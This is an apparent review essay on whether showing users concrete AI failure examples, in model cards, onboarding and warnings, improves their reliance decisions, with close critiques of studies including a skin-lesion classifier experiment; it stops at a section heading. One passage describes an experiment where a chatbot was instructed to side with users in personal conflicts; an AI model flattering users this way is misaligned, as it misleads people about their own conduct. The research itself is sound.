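# Do concrete failure examples in AI documentation improve users' reliance decisions?

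## Failure examples and the measurement of reliance

Many people now make decisions with advice from an artificial intelligence (AI) system. A doctor compares her own reading of a scan with a classifier's label, and a traveller asks a chatbot which visa he needs. Some of this advice is wrong. Researchers use the word "reliance" for whether a person accepts, rejects or checks the advice. Developers who want people to rely on a system sensibly must tell them it makes mistakes. One way is to show a failure example, a single concrete case in which the AI gave a wrong output, next to the right answer. Failure examples appear in tutorials, in warnings, in the explanations that accompany an output, and in model cards, which are short documents describing a model's uses, test results and limitations.

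It is unclear whether concrete failure examples improve users' reliance decisions. Suppose a plant-identification app once mistook hemlock for wild carrot, and a user sees the photograph with both names. The user might learn to doubt the app on white-flowered plants of the carrot family, or might come to doubt it in general and start overruling it on roses and oaks, which it names correctly nearly every time. The photograph doesn't show which other plants the app is likely to misidentify, so the user has to guess.

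### Five ways to disclose that a system errs

The app's developer could show users a worked failure example, such as the hemlock picture with the correction beside it. The developer could instead publish an overall accuracy figure, such as 92% of test photographs identified correctly, or print a general warning that the app makes mistakes. Another option is to describe a failure pattern, meaning a kind of case the AI often gets wrong, such as blurred photographs. The developer could also say nothing and let users come across failures in use, if they notice them.

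An accuracy figure helps with trust calibration, how closely a user's estimate of the AI's reliability matches its actual reliability. But the figure is the same for every photograph, so it gives the user no reason to rely on the AI more for one than for another. It also holds only for cases like those in the test set. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) stresses that people often use AI systems on other kinds of cases.

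A general warning has the same weakness and doesn't even include the number. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested one on 131 people who sorted images into two categories. The experimenters made up the "AI" advice, so the result is about people, not any particular model. Some participants first read that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to use the advice, while the others read a neutral description. The warned participants were at most slightly better at resisting wrong advice, and they benefited less from correct advice.

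Users can identify cases where a system is likely to fail from a described failure pattern, if the developer knows the pattern and the users can recognise it. A failure example requires less of the developer but more of the user, who must work out the pattern from one instance. It can also lead to anchoring, which means giving too much weight to the first or most striking information received. Failures that users encounter in practice come from their own kind of work, but in a random order. Practice with corrected errors may not help either. In the experiment by He and colleagues, worked failure cases lowered reliance without making it more appropriate.

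All of this assumes that the AI's errors have a pattern. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes systematic errors, which people may learn to identify, from random errors, which they cannot. If every error is random, the best policy is always to follow the AI if it is more accurate than the user and never to follow it if it is less accurate. Failure examples would then give users no basis for choosing which advice to follow.

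### Four outcomes and two ratios

Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect AI output, and under-reliance is rejecting correct AI output. These definitions are harder to apply to data than to state, because a user whose final answer matches the AI's may have already held that answer before seeing the AI's output.

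For this reason Schemmer and colleagues have the user answer first, then see the advice, then answer again. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. The researchers keep only the four in which either the first answer or the advice is right, but not both, because the others reveal little about whether the user relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

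| User's first answer | AI's advice | User's final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

Two ratios summarise the table over many cases. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the first two rows and is the share of cases in which the user switched to the AI's advice, out of all cases in which the user was initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the last two rows and is the share in which the user kept their own answer, out of all cases in which the user was initially right and the AI was wrong. Both run from 0 to 1, and a user who judged advice perfectly would score 1 on each.

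The reason for keeping two numbers is that they can move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) gives an instance with example-based explanations, which show comparable cases instead of reasons or highlighted features. Participants who saw examples had a higher RAIR than participants who saw highlighted features, and a lower RSR than participants who saw no explanation. They took more good advice and also more bad advice. (The examples were not failure examples.)

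Schemmer and colleagues tested their ratios on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was a support vector machine, an older, simple text classifier, with 86% accuracy in testing. The researchers chose 16 reviews, half of which the AI had classified correctly. One group saw only the AI's advice, while the other also saw highlights on the words that most influenced it. RAIR was 29.6% with advice alone and 38.9% with highlighted words, a difference of borderline statistical significance. RSR did not differ detectably between the groups, at 71.9% and 69.5% respectively.

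With bare advice, people kept their own answer in 72% of the cases where the AI was wrong and they were right (the RSR), and in about 70% of the cases where the AI was right and they were wrong (an RAIR of about 30%). The researchers interpreted the RSR as skill at spotting bad advice, but the two ratios together suggest that people mostly kept their own answer whether or not the advice was good. If someone chose at random, with the same chance of keeping their answer in every case, the two ratios would add up to 100%. With highlighted words the sum rose to about 108%, a small sign that people could tell good advice from bad.

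The two-step procedure has a drawback, which Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge. People who have just committed to an answer may cling to it, which could explain part of the low RAIR. Outside the laboratory, few users write down an answer before looking at the AI's. The ratios also require a clear right answer, so they suit classifiers better than chatbots, whose replies can be partly right. Still, the procedure has become standard. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour, and 20 of them used two or more steps.

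### A hundred cases

In a hypothetical set of 100 cases with two possible answers each, an AI is right on 80, and a user working alone is right on 60% of any subset. The AI's errors are concentrated in a recognisable group of 20 cases, such as blurred photographs, where it is right only 5 times. On the other 80 cases it is right 75 times, or about 94%.

| What the user does | Right answers | RAIR | RSR |
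|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 80 | 100% | 0% |
| Ignores it on a random quarter of the cases | 75 | 75% | 25% |
| Ignores it only on the group of 20 | 87 | 94% | 75% |
| Ignores it on the group and on 40 cases that merely look similar | 73.5 | 47% | 88% |

The user in the second row has learned only that the AI errs. They follow the AI on 75 cases and get 60 right, then get 15 right on the 25 cases they do themselves. Their total of 75 is five fewer than they would have got by following the AI on every case. The user in the third row has learned where the AI errs, and gets 75 right answers from the AI and 12 from their own work on the hard group, for a total of 87. The user in the last row has learned the same lesson but applies it too broadly. They do 60 cases themselves and get 36 right, and the AI gets 37.5 right on the other 40. Their total of 73.5 is the lowest in the table,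 even though they doubt the AI on every case in the hard group.

Each time users doubt the AI on a case inside the group, they gain about a third of a right answer on average, because their 60% accuracy replaces the AI's 25%. Each doubt outside the group loses about as much, because 60% replaces 94%. A user who recognises the whole group can therefore doubt the AI about 20 times outside it before the failure example does net harm. The example's value depends on how well users can tell which cases belong to the group.

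The more accurate the AI, the fewer misplaced doubts it takes to cancel the benefit of recognising the cases it handles badly. Suppose the troublesome group shrinks to 4 cases, with the AI still right on a quarter of them and right on 99% of the rest. Recognising the group now yields 1.4 extra right answers, and doubting the AI on four cases outside the group cancels that gain. Results from experiments with weak models therefore need careful interpretation. People may generalise from an error in much the same way whatever the model, but generalising too far loses more right answers as the model improves.

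The last row also has the highest RSR. An experimenter who measured only over-reliance would rank that user first, and would count a failure example as a success even if it only frightened people. This is a real risk. Raees and Papangelis counted 13 studies that reported over-reliance as a metric and only 8 that reported under-reliance.

### More or less reliance, or better-placed reliance

A user's reliance can change in two ways. The user can follow the AI more or less often overall, or can get better at telling right advice from wrong, which researchers call discrimination. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) formalise this distinction in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They begin by criticising the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which only classifies each decision as right or wrong. That definition treats a user who followed bad advice when they and the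 AI were about equally likely to be right the same as one who followed it when their own judgement was far more likely to be correct.

Their alternative starts with the level of reliance, which is the share of disagreements in which the user goes with the AI. The appropriate level is the one an ideally rational decision-maker would reach with the same information. A user can fall short of that ideal in two ways. Reliance loss is what the user loses by following the AI too often or too rarely, even if they choose the best possible cases in which to follow it. Discrimination loss is what they lose by following it in the wrong cases.

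If the user's and the AI's errors are independent within each set, the two disagree in 44 of the hundred cases. The user who doubts the AI only in the troublesome group sides with it in 33 of those disagreements, and the user who doubts it in a random quarter of cases does the same on average. Their level of reliance is identical, and it is exactly the appropriate level if group membership is the only clue available. Yet the first user gets 87 answers right and the second gets 75. The gap of 12 is all discrimination loss, so encouraging users to trust the AI more or less would not close it.

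Guo and colleagues found something similar in real data. They reanalysed a 2021 experiment in which people answered questions from the American law-school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues suggest that designers should help users tell when the AI will succeed and when it will fail, instead of adjusting trust overall. This is the best theoretical argument for failure examples, but it supports descriptions of failure patterns equally well, and it leaves open whether people can learn the distinction from a few cases.

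### Trust, team accuracy and error prediction

Researchers have evaluated lessons that use failure examples by how much people say they trust the AI, how many final answers are correct, and whether people can predict the AI's errors. A lesson can improve results on one measure but not another.

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who does not trust a bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best choice. In their hotel-review experiment, RAIR rose with highlighted words while trust ratings barely changed, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale. Trust can also change without a lasting change in behaviour. Peters and Scharlau lowered the accuracy of their invented advice from about 90% to 45% over three blocks of trials and then restored it. Performance and reported trust both dropped, but only performance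 returned to its earlier level.

Trust ratings still have some value. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more reliance on the AI followed its advice more, but their reports accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. In the hotel-review experiment, higher trust was associated with a higher RAIR and a lower RSR. Trust there tracked how much people relied on the AI, which is not evidence that they relied on it in the right cases.

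Team accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right when a person decides with AI help, seems closer to what matters, but it mixes the user's skill with the AI's. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), Mishra, Holstein and colleagues had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1. The researchers chose the listings to make the advice right on 75% of them, so that figure does not measure the model's general ability. Some participants saw only the model's verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, each with reasons. Team accuracy was 61.8% in the group that saw only the verdict and 66.9% in the group with the fullest display.

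Scores rose because people agreed with the AI more often, and it was usually right. With the fullest display, they accepted right advice 77.4% of the time, compared with 67.8% when they saw only the verdict. They also accepted wrong advice more often, 64.6% of the time compared with 56.2%. The gap between the two acceptance rates, which reflects how well people told right advice from wrong, barely changed. Agreeing every time would have given them a score of 75%. Schoeffer and colleagues point out in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* that two interventions can produce the same gain in accuracy even when one raises reliance and the other lowers it.

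Failure examples tend to make people doubt the AI, so the distortion is usually in the opposite direction. In the hundred cases, ignoring the AI on a random quarter reduced the number of right answers by five. Had the AI been right on only 50 cases, with the user still right on 60%, ignoring it on a random quarter would have raised the total from 50 to 52.5. An experimenter would therefore report that the failure example worked if the AI was weak and backfired if it was strong, although users had learned the same thing in both cases.

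Asking people to predict where the AI will err comes closest to testing their mental model, their beliefs about when it succeeds and fails, and some researchers have proposed it as a replacement for team accuracy. But the result again depends on the scoring. The user who overextended the lesson to 60 cases would flag 17.5 of the AI's 20 errors on average, while the user who applied it only to the troublesome group would flag 15. Counting only the errors caught would favour the first user, who gives far fewer right answers.

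Predicting that the AI will probably be wrong helps users only if they can answer better themselves or ask someone who can. If a user could answer only 4 of the 20 hard cases correctly and the AI answers 5 correctly, the user would do slightly worse by overruling it on those cases, even knowing that it was likely to be wrong.

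## Model cards: what they say about failures and whether they change behaviour

Developers usually describe a model's weaknesses in its model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the format and argued for it partly from a concrete failure. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition software did not detect her face. She and other researchers later measured such systems' errors and showed that the errors fell disproportionately on some groups, including darker-skinned women. Her experience was a failure example, while the later measurements established a failure pattern, which is what the model card template calls for.

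The template has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. Several of these can cover failures. Under intended use, developers list unsuitable uses, such as processing texts below a certain length. Under results, they break error rates down by group or condition instead of giving a single overall figure. Mitchell and colleagues also want developers to test on difficult cases, such as photographs of children and elderly people for a model built for a workplace. But no section requires developers to show an individual input with the model's wrong output and the right answer.

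The sample card for a smile detector in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" shows that error rates alone can help a user decide when to trust the detector. The share of "smiling" verdicts that are wrong is much higher for older men than for other groups. A user who knows this can doubt a "smiling" verdict on an older man and still trust it for other groups, without seeing any misjudged photographs. This works because most users can recognise an older man. A photograph might add more where the card describes the conditions for failure vaguely, as with "poor lighting".

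Model cards mainly help people choose a model. Mitchell and colleagues intended them for developers, policymakers and organisations considering a purchase, as well as people affected by a model. Someone looking at a single output has to decide whether to accept it. A card helps with that decision only if the user remembers the failure pattern it describes and notices that the case fits. Mitchell and colleagues left the study of how readers interpret cards to future work.

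### How often developers describe limitations

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined the models on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share them. In October 2022, 32,111 of its 74,970 models had a card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect the sections of each card and found a training section in 74.3% of cards but a limitations section in only 17.4%. Among the 100 most downloaded models with cards, 39% had a limitations section. The overall share of cards with a limitations section was falling over time.

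Even a completed limitations section may not help users decide which outputs to doubt. Some developers warned that their training text came unfiltered from the internet and might contain biases, a warning that could apply to any output. Others gave more useful warnings. One developer warned that a summary might leave out anything after the first 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a long text, which a user can check for by looking at the text's length. Among the top 100, 89% of completed sections contained disclaimers, such as that the model was not ready for commercial use. These may help someone decide whether to use the model at all.

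Liang and colleagues sorted the content into disclaimers, limitations of the data and limitations of the model. They did not count how many cards included a failure example. The figures are also for 2022, and most of the cards came from individual developers and small groups, not from the companies behind today's leading chatbots.

### Adding cards to 42 models

The same researchers also tested whether cards affect how often people download a model. They picked 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a new card for each, averaging 597 words. They compared the change in weekly downloads, from the three weeks before the new cards to the three weeks after, with the change for 92 similar models that got no new card. Subtracting the second change from the first removes any general rise or fall in traffic.

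The team uploaded the cards in two batches, a week apart, and the results differed. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2% (95% confidence interval −1.5% to 5.9%). Downloads in the comparison group rose by 2.4%, so there was no sign of an effect. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29.0% (interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while those in the comparison group did not change significantly.

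Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell within the three weeks after both uploads, and a general slump would have lowered the comparison group's downloads too. Chance is at least as likely an explanation. The researchers measured each model against its own earlier downloads, so a single model whose downloads tripled would have added 12.5 percentage points to the average of a batch of 16. The experiment is weak evidence that cards increase downloads.

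Download counts show that people obtained a model, not whether they later accepted its wrong outputs or rejected its correct ones, so they are not evidence about reliance. Downloads could even fall because a card was useful, if an honest limitations section persuaded people with unsuitable projects to look elsewhere. The new cards also covered training, uses and many other topics, so any effect could have come from clearer instructions rather than the description of failures.

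### What readers missed in a standard card

For *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues interviewed ten experts, then had 20 analysts without formal training in machine learning think aloud as they explored a model card. The card described a version of DistilBERT, a small language model, that its developers had trained further to label sentences as positive or negative.

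Almost half of the readers could not correctly explain what the model did. Four thought it was a general text classifier and could not anticipate its outputs, and one mistook the training dataset for the model. Three of those who explained it correctly were unsure of their answer. The confusion arose partly because the information was spread over two cards, one for the original model and one for the version with further training. Readers who do not know what a model will output can't make much use of a list of cases in which the output is wrong. Statements about misuse also did not help some readers. One analyst agreed that unintended uses were important but did not see how to tell which uses were unintended.

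The researchers then demonstrated an interactive card with plainer language, warnings about small samples, and charts of performance on different groups of sentences. The analysts could type in their own sentences, see the model's label and record whether they disagreed with it. They could also upload a dataset. Of the 20 analysts, 18 found this card easier to read and understand, and 15 valued being able to add examples. One liked not having to take the developer's word for how well the model worked. Four found the text, charts and options too much.

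An analyst who types in a sentence and gets a wrong label has produced a failure example from their own kind of work, whereas examples that a developer selects may have little to do with the user's cases. But a handful of sentences is a poor sample. Someone who tries five and gets five right labels may conclude that the model is reliable, even though a model that mislabels a fifth of such sentences would label all five correctly about a third of the time.

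Crisan and colleagues hoped that trying out inputs would encourage "productive skepticism", an attitude neither too trusting nor too dismissive. They did not test whether this improved decisions, because the analysts never used the model for a task. Every analyst also saw the standard card first, so some of the improvement in understanding may have come from seeing the model a second time.

### What pathologists wanted to know

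For *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides the reasons behind each prediction, the pathologists wanted to know the system's known strengths and limitations, what its developers had optimised it for, and whether it tended to grade cancers severely or leniently. They compared this to what they learn about colleagues they ask for second opinions.

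A follow-up paper, *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021), describes preparing onboarding materials for an AI assistant for pathologists. Pathologists wanted to know how the system handled particular kinds of difficult case, such as crushed tissue. The developers did not know at first, because nobody had labelled the test images by these kinds. Knowledge of the system's stranger errors was scattered among the engineers. A developer in this position could have published a single failure example straight away, but would have had to label the images before describing a pattern of failures.

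The team did use failure examples, but for the unusual purpose of preventing under-reliance. The model matched visual patterns and had no explicit knowledge of biology, so it might mark half of a single gland as cancerous and the other half as healthy. No pathologist would make that error, and one who saw it without warning might stop trusting the system on cases it handled well. The team therefore explained how the model worked and included one or two examples of bewildering errors. A few pathologists said afterwards that the explanations of limitations and odd behaviour had made errors less startling.

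General pathologists sometimes grade the mildest cancers, grade group 1, as group 2, and the model was better at telling the two apart. The onboarding therefore advised pathologists to consider the model's answer carefully if they were unsure between the groups and it said group 1. They found this rule most useful. It depends on comparing the users' errors with the model's, so it could not have come from the model's error rates alone. Pathologists who saw ordinary accuracy metrics did not know what to do with them.

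Twenty pathologists then graded biopsies with and without the system, and 17 completed a survey about the onboarding. Nine of them mentioned the rule when asked what they remembered. With the system's help, those nine graded 78% of cases correctly, compared with 72% for the eight who did not mention it. Without help, the groups scored 71% and 69%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

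This is consistent with the rule improving reliance, but Cai and colleagues made the comparison after the fact and say that it can't establish cause. Pathologists who remembered the rule may simply have paid more attention to the system. The study also had no group that used the system without onboarding. And because the team reported only accuracy, it is unclear whether the nine followed more correct advice, resisted more incorrect advice, or both.

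### Tests of labels with lay readers

Experiments on AI labels have mostly measured attitudes. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues surveyed 302 people about imagined systems for tasks such as medical diagnosis, hiring and choosing music (*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, 2023). A label certifying that a system had passed an audit raised trust and willingness to use it, especially where the stakes were high. Pfeuffer found similar effects from traffic-light ratings on imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants. Neither study tested whether people would rely on the right outputs, because participants had no outputs to accept or reject.

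Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, varied the content of labels in more detail. They showed 340 American patients labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. Each label combined eight kinds of information, such as accuracy, regulatory approval and a doctor's oversight. Patients were more likely to trust and accept the device if the label reported high accuracy, approval, oversight or an advantage over usual care. One of the eight kinds was called "generalizability and limitations", but its two versions differed in how the developers had validated the device. No label gave an example of the app missing an irregular heartbeat or raising a false alarm.

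Chen and Sundar (2023) came closer to varying whether users saw failures. Their 430 participants used a prototype classifier whose training data had been labelled well or badly. Some saw it make racially biased predictions, some saw unbiased ones, and others got no performance information. Evidence of careful labelling made the training data seem more credible, which raised trust, but not when the system showed bias. Visible failures can apparently override reassuring documentation. However, the finding concerns trust and provides little evidence about whether participants could tell which later predictions to doubt.

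*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these experiments, also looked at what people took away from the AI's advice. In it, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, with instructions to treat the user's behaviour as justified, so the result is about how people respond to flattery, not how often any model flatters by default. One group saw no banner above the chat, and a second saw one stating only that the chatbot was AI. A third group read that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth read this plus a statement that such agreement harms relationships and well-being.

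The two explicit warnings lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. They did not detectably change how much people thought they were in the right, or whether they intended to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change perceptions of the AI without reducing its influence.

The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weaker than the title suggests. The researchers decided in advance that a benefit below 0.15 standard deviations would be too small to matter. The warnings lowered people's belief that they were right by 0.08 and 0.09, with confidence intervals extending to reductions of 0.19 and 0.20. A meaningful benefit therefore remains possible, and it could be as large as the effect on trust. For the intention to make amends, the data ruled out a meaningful benefit only for the stronger warning.

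Both warnings described a failure pattern without an example. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a general warning may fail because readers do not think it applies to them. A transcript in which the chatbot sided with someone who was plainly at fault might be harder to dismiss, but they did not test one.

None of these five label studies varied failure examples and then measured which outputs people accepted. To test whether failure examples improve reliance, an experimenter must control what people see before they use a system and then record their decisions, as researchers have done with a skin lesion classifier.

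## A skin-lesion classifier: good and bad examples before use

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested whether examples shown before use change how people judge an AI's predictions. They preregistered their hypotheses and ran the experiment online in October 2025 with 418 adults in the UK. The study is one of the closest tests of the value of good and bad examples, though participants rated the predictions but didn't have to accept or reject them.

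The AI was an image classifier that separates melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. It used EfficientNetV2-S, a small neural network design from 2021. In tests on random pairs of one melanoma and one mole, it scored the melanoma higher about 95% of the time. For each photograph, participants saw a melanoma score from 0 to 100 and a reliability score, which reflected how closely the image resembled the classifier's training images. They also saw a map of the areas that most influenced the prediction, with an expert's outline of the lesion. The display came from a tool that Katzke, Yalçıner and colleagues built to let lay people explore when the classifier does well and badly (*SkinSplain*, 2025).

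### Five introductions

All participants read about the promise and risks of medical AI, learned a standard checklist for suspicious moles, and found out how accurate the classifier was overall. Each of the five groups then got a different introduction.

| Group | What the introduction added | Average trust in the predictions (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | Nothing | 66.8 |
| Confident examples | Two predictions made with high confidence | 69.8 |
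| Unconfident examples | Two predictions made with low confidence | 71.3 |
| Mixed examples | One of each | 71.2 |
| Mixed examples and demonstration | One of each, plus the effect of small changes to the image | 73.1 |

The demonstration showed that rotating a photograph slightly, blurring it or changing its brightness could greatly alter the classifier's output, even though the lesion was the same. In an example from Katzke and colleagues, changing the brightness of a blurred photograph of a benign mole changed how much weight the classifier gave to irrelevant marks outside the mole.

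Anyone with access to a classifier can easily make a demonstration like this by blurring a photograph and running it again, without the labelling that the pathology assistant's developers needed. The developer does not need to know the right answer either, because if a lesion scores 10 in one version and 90 in another, at least one score must be badly off. The demonstration also suggests that the classifier fails on poor photographs, which users can recognise and often fix by taking a better picture.

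Each participant then judged 15 predictions from one of five case sets. Every set included a confident correct prediction, a confident wrong one and a very unconfident one. The researchers also picked cases in which the scores and the map gave conflicting signals, such as a high melanoma score with a low reliability score. They drew the other nine at random but made sure each set contained at least one missed melanoma and one false alarm.

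For every prediction, participants used three sliders to rate how much they trusted it, how trustworthy it seemed and how accurate they thought it was. The 10% of participants with the best accuracy estimates earned a £1.50 bonus. Participants also filled in a 30-item questionnaire about their trust in the system as a whole before and after the 15 cases. They never learned which predictions were right.

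### Higher ratings after a demonstration of weakness

The group that saw the demonstration rated their trust in the predictions 6.3 points higher out of 100 than the group with no examples, and estimated the predictions' accuracy 5.9 points higher. Both differences remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for participants' general readiness to trust AI, relevant knowledge and similar factors. No other group differed detectably from the group with no examples on these ratings. On the questionnaire about the whole system, some differences disappeared after the same adjustment.

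Surprisingly, people who saw how easily the output could change ended up with more trust, possibly because the demonstration helped them understand what caused errors. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, describes earlier experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues with a simulated decision aid. People who saw the aid make errors came to distrust even reliable aids, unless they were also told why the aid might err. Control may also matter. Katzke and colleagues cite research in which people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust it slightly. Users of the classifier have some control too, since they can retake a photograph if they know that blur causes problems.

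But the experiment does not show that the demonstration caused the rise. The group that saw it had also seen one confident and one unconfident prediction, so the fair comparison is with the group that saw only those two predictions. The two groups differed by 1.9 points in trust and about 2.7 in estimated accuracy, and neither difference was statistically significant. Ventura and colleagues single out the disclosure of limitations as the one introduction that mattered, but their data support only the weaker claim that the fullest introduction produced higher ratings than the barest one.

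Developers who worry that admitting a weakness will frighten users away can take some reassurance from the data. Judging by the reported standard errors, the demonstration is unlikely to have lowered average trust by more than about 3 points. Participants who were shown it evidently noticed it, because they scored higher than the others on two questions that checked this (3.99 against 3.40 on a five-point scale).

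### Unconfident predictions are not errors

Average trust was 1.5 points higher after the unconfident examples than after the confident ones, but the margin of error was roughly 5 points either way, so the difference was not statistically detectable. The result is consistent with a small effect in either direction, but not with a large loss of trust from the unconfident examples.

Ventura and colleagues called the unconfident predictions negative examples. The researchers chose them for their low confidence, and an unconfident prediction can easily be right, so they were not failure examples. Someone who sees one learns that the display signals doubt in difficult cases, which is a reason to trust the system more when no such signal appears. A failure example, such as a melanoma that the classifier gives a score of 3 and a high reliability score, can instead teach users that the display can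 look reassuring when the prediction is dangerously wrong. None of the five introductions was designed to show that.

The comparison was also weak because even the group given no examples had usually seen many predictions before the rated cases began. Everyone could practise on the interface by clicking through different predictions, and the typical participant did so 13 times. Seeing two more in the introduction may have added little, so it is hard to conclude from the small differences between groups that examples are useless, even examples of the kind tested.

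The test also may have given participants no chance to use what they learned from the demonstration. It taught them to be wary of distorted photographs, but the test photographs came from a research collection and the researchers did not distort them. A better test would mix clear and blurred photographs and check whether trust fell only for the blurred ones.

### Thirty-one per cent against three

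Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between participants' trust ratings and six measures of the classifier's actual performance. These included its overall accuracy, its accuracy on the 15 cases the participant saw, its precision (the share of its melanoma predictions that are right) and its recall (the share of real melanomas that it detects). A participant whose trust ratings averaged 70 on a set of cases where the classifier was right 80% of the time would be 10 points off on accuracy.

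For the case-by-case trust ratings, the set of cases participants saw explained 30.6% of the variation in this distance, averaged over the six figures. The introduction explained only a further 3.2%. Ventura and colleagues infer that participants noticed how good the predictions in their set were, and that experience with a system matters more than information given beforehand.

This does not follow. Everyone with the same case set has their rating compared with the same performance figure, so the distance will vary between sets even if nobody notices any difference in quality. Suppose ratings have the same average in every set and a standard deviation of 12 points, which is close to the real spread. Suppose the classifier's accuracy varies between sets with a standard deviation of 8 points, or just over one prediction in 15. If the distance is the rating minus the accuracy, the case set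 will then explain 64/(64 + 144), or 31%, of its variation. If participants had tracked the quality of their set perfectly, the case set would explain none of it.

The results for the individual metrics fit this account. The case set explained the most variation when the researchers used precision, recall or a combination of the two. These metrics depend on fewer cases than accuracy does, so they probably varied more between sets.

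*Ten Difference Score Myths* (Edwards, 2001) describes the same kind of mistake in research on job satisfaction. Many studies had subtracted employees' expectations from their experiences and found that the difference correlated with satisfaction, which seemed to show that employees are satisfied when their expectations are met. Later analyses that kept the two measures separate found that satisfaction depended on employees' experiences, regardless of what they had expected. Edwards recommends including both measures in the analysis instead of the difference between them.

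The unsubtracted trust ratings give a fairer comparison. The case set explained 6.4% of their variation and the introduction a further 5.4%, so the two mattered about equally. The 31% is therefore not evidence that experience counts for more than description, though it may well do so in other settings. Plant operators, for example, learn more from failures they meet in training than from descriptions of them.

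Even the 6.4% does not necessarily mean that participants recognised better predictions, because a case set could also earn higher ratings if the classifier happened to match their own impressions. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021), 301 people predicted whether speed daters wanted to meet again, with advice from one of three invented models. All three models were right on 70% of the first 20 tasks, but they agreed with most people's confident answers on 40%, 70% or 100% of those tasks. On later tasks, people followed the model more if it had agreed with them more often, whether its advice was right or wrong. The effect may have been weaker in the skin-lesion experiment, where participants knew the classifier's overall accuracy. When Lu and Yin told people in a second experiment how accurate the model had been, its earlier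 agreement with them no longer had a clear effect on reliance.

Participants got no feedback on the 15 cases, so they had little chance to learn from them. Trust fell by about 0.2 points per case, but this decline was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included the introductions. Ventura and colleagues tried to model how calibration changed from case to case but could not get reliable estimates, so they found no evidence that it improved with experience. The experiment did not test what people would learn if told which predictions were wrong.

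### Ratings in place of decisions

The three sliders measured nearly the same thing. Ratings of trust and trustworthiness had a correlation of 0.93 with each other, and correlations of 0.87 and 0.91 with estimated accuracy. The demonstration group's higher trust ratings therefore don't independently confirm its higher accuracy estimates. The overlap helps measure trust calibration, because a trust rating here is close to an accuracy estimate. However, people may have moved the three sliders together without thinking about what each one meant.

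A bigger problem is that the calibration measure uses averages, so someone who gave all 15 predictions the same rating could still score perfectly. In all five groups, average trust did not differ significantly from the classifier's accuracy on the cases people saw, but participants could have produced this result without being able to tell right predictions from wrong ones at all. The result also leaves it unclear whether the higher trust in the demonstration group was an improvement or a mistake.

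Ratings and decisions can also have different causes. Participants' general readiness to trust AI was among the most consistent predictors of their ratings, but according to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier studies found that this trait does not predict whether people rely on an AI's advice.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 623 lay people each looked at 12 photographs and decided, with and without AI help, whether each showed melanoma or a mole. The classifier, a ViT-B/32 network, was right on 10 of each participant's 12 photographs. When participants saw only its prediction and confidence, their accuracy rose by 8.6 percentage points on the photographs it got right and fell by 14.6 points on those it got wrong. Their overall accuracy rose by 4.8 points.

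Another group also read explanations written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the classifier was right and fell by 21.1 points when it was wrong. This group had the largest overall gain, 7.7 points, but was also the most easily misled. As in the used-car experiment, people who saw more explanation followed the AI more, whether or not it was right.

Ventura and colleagues found higher trust after their fullest introduction. This increase could have the same effect on decisions, or it could be mainly in trust of correct predictions. The data are public, so other researchers could check by comparing each group's ratings of correct predictions with its ratings of wrong ones.

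## Plant operators and drivers: told of failures or trained on them

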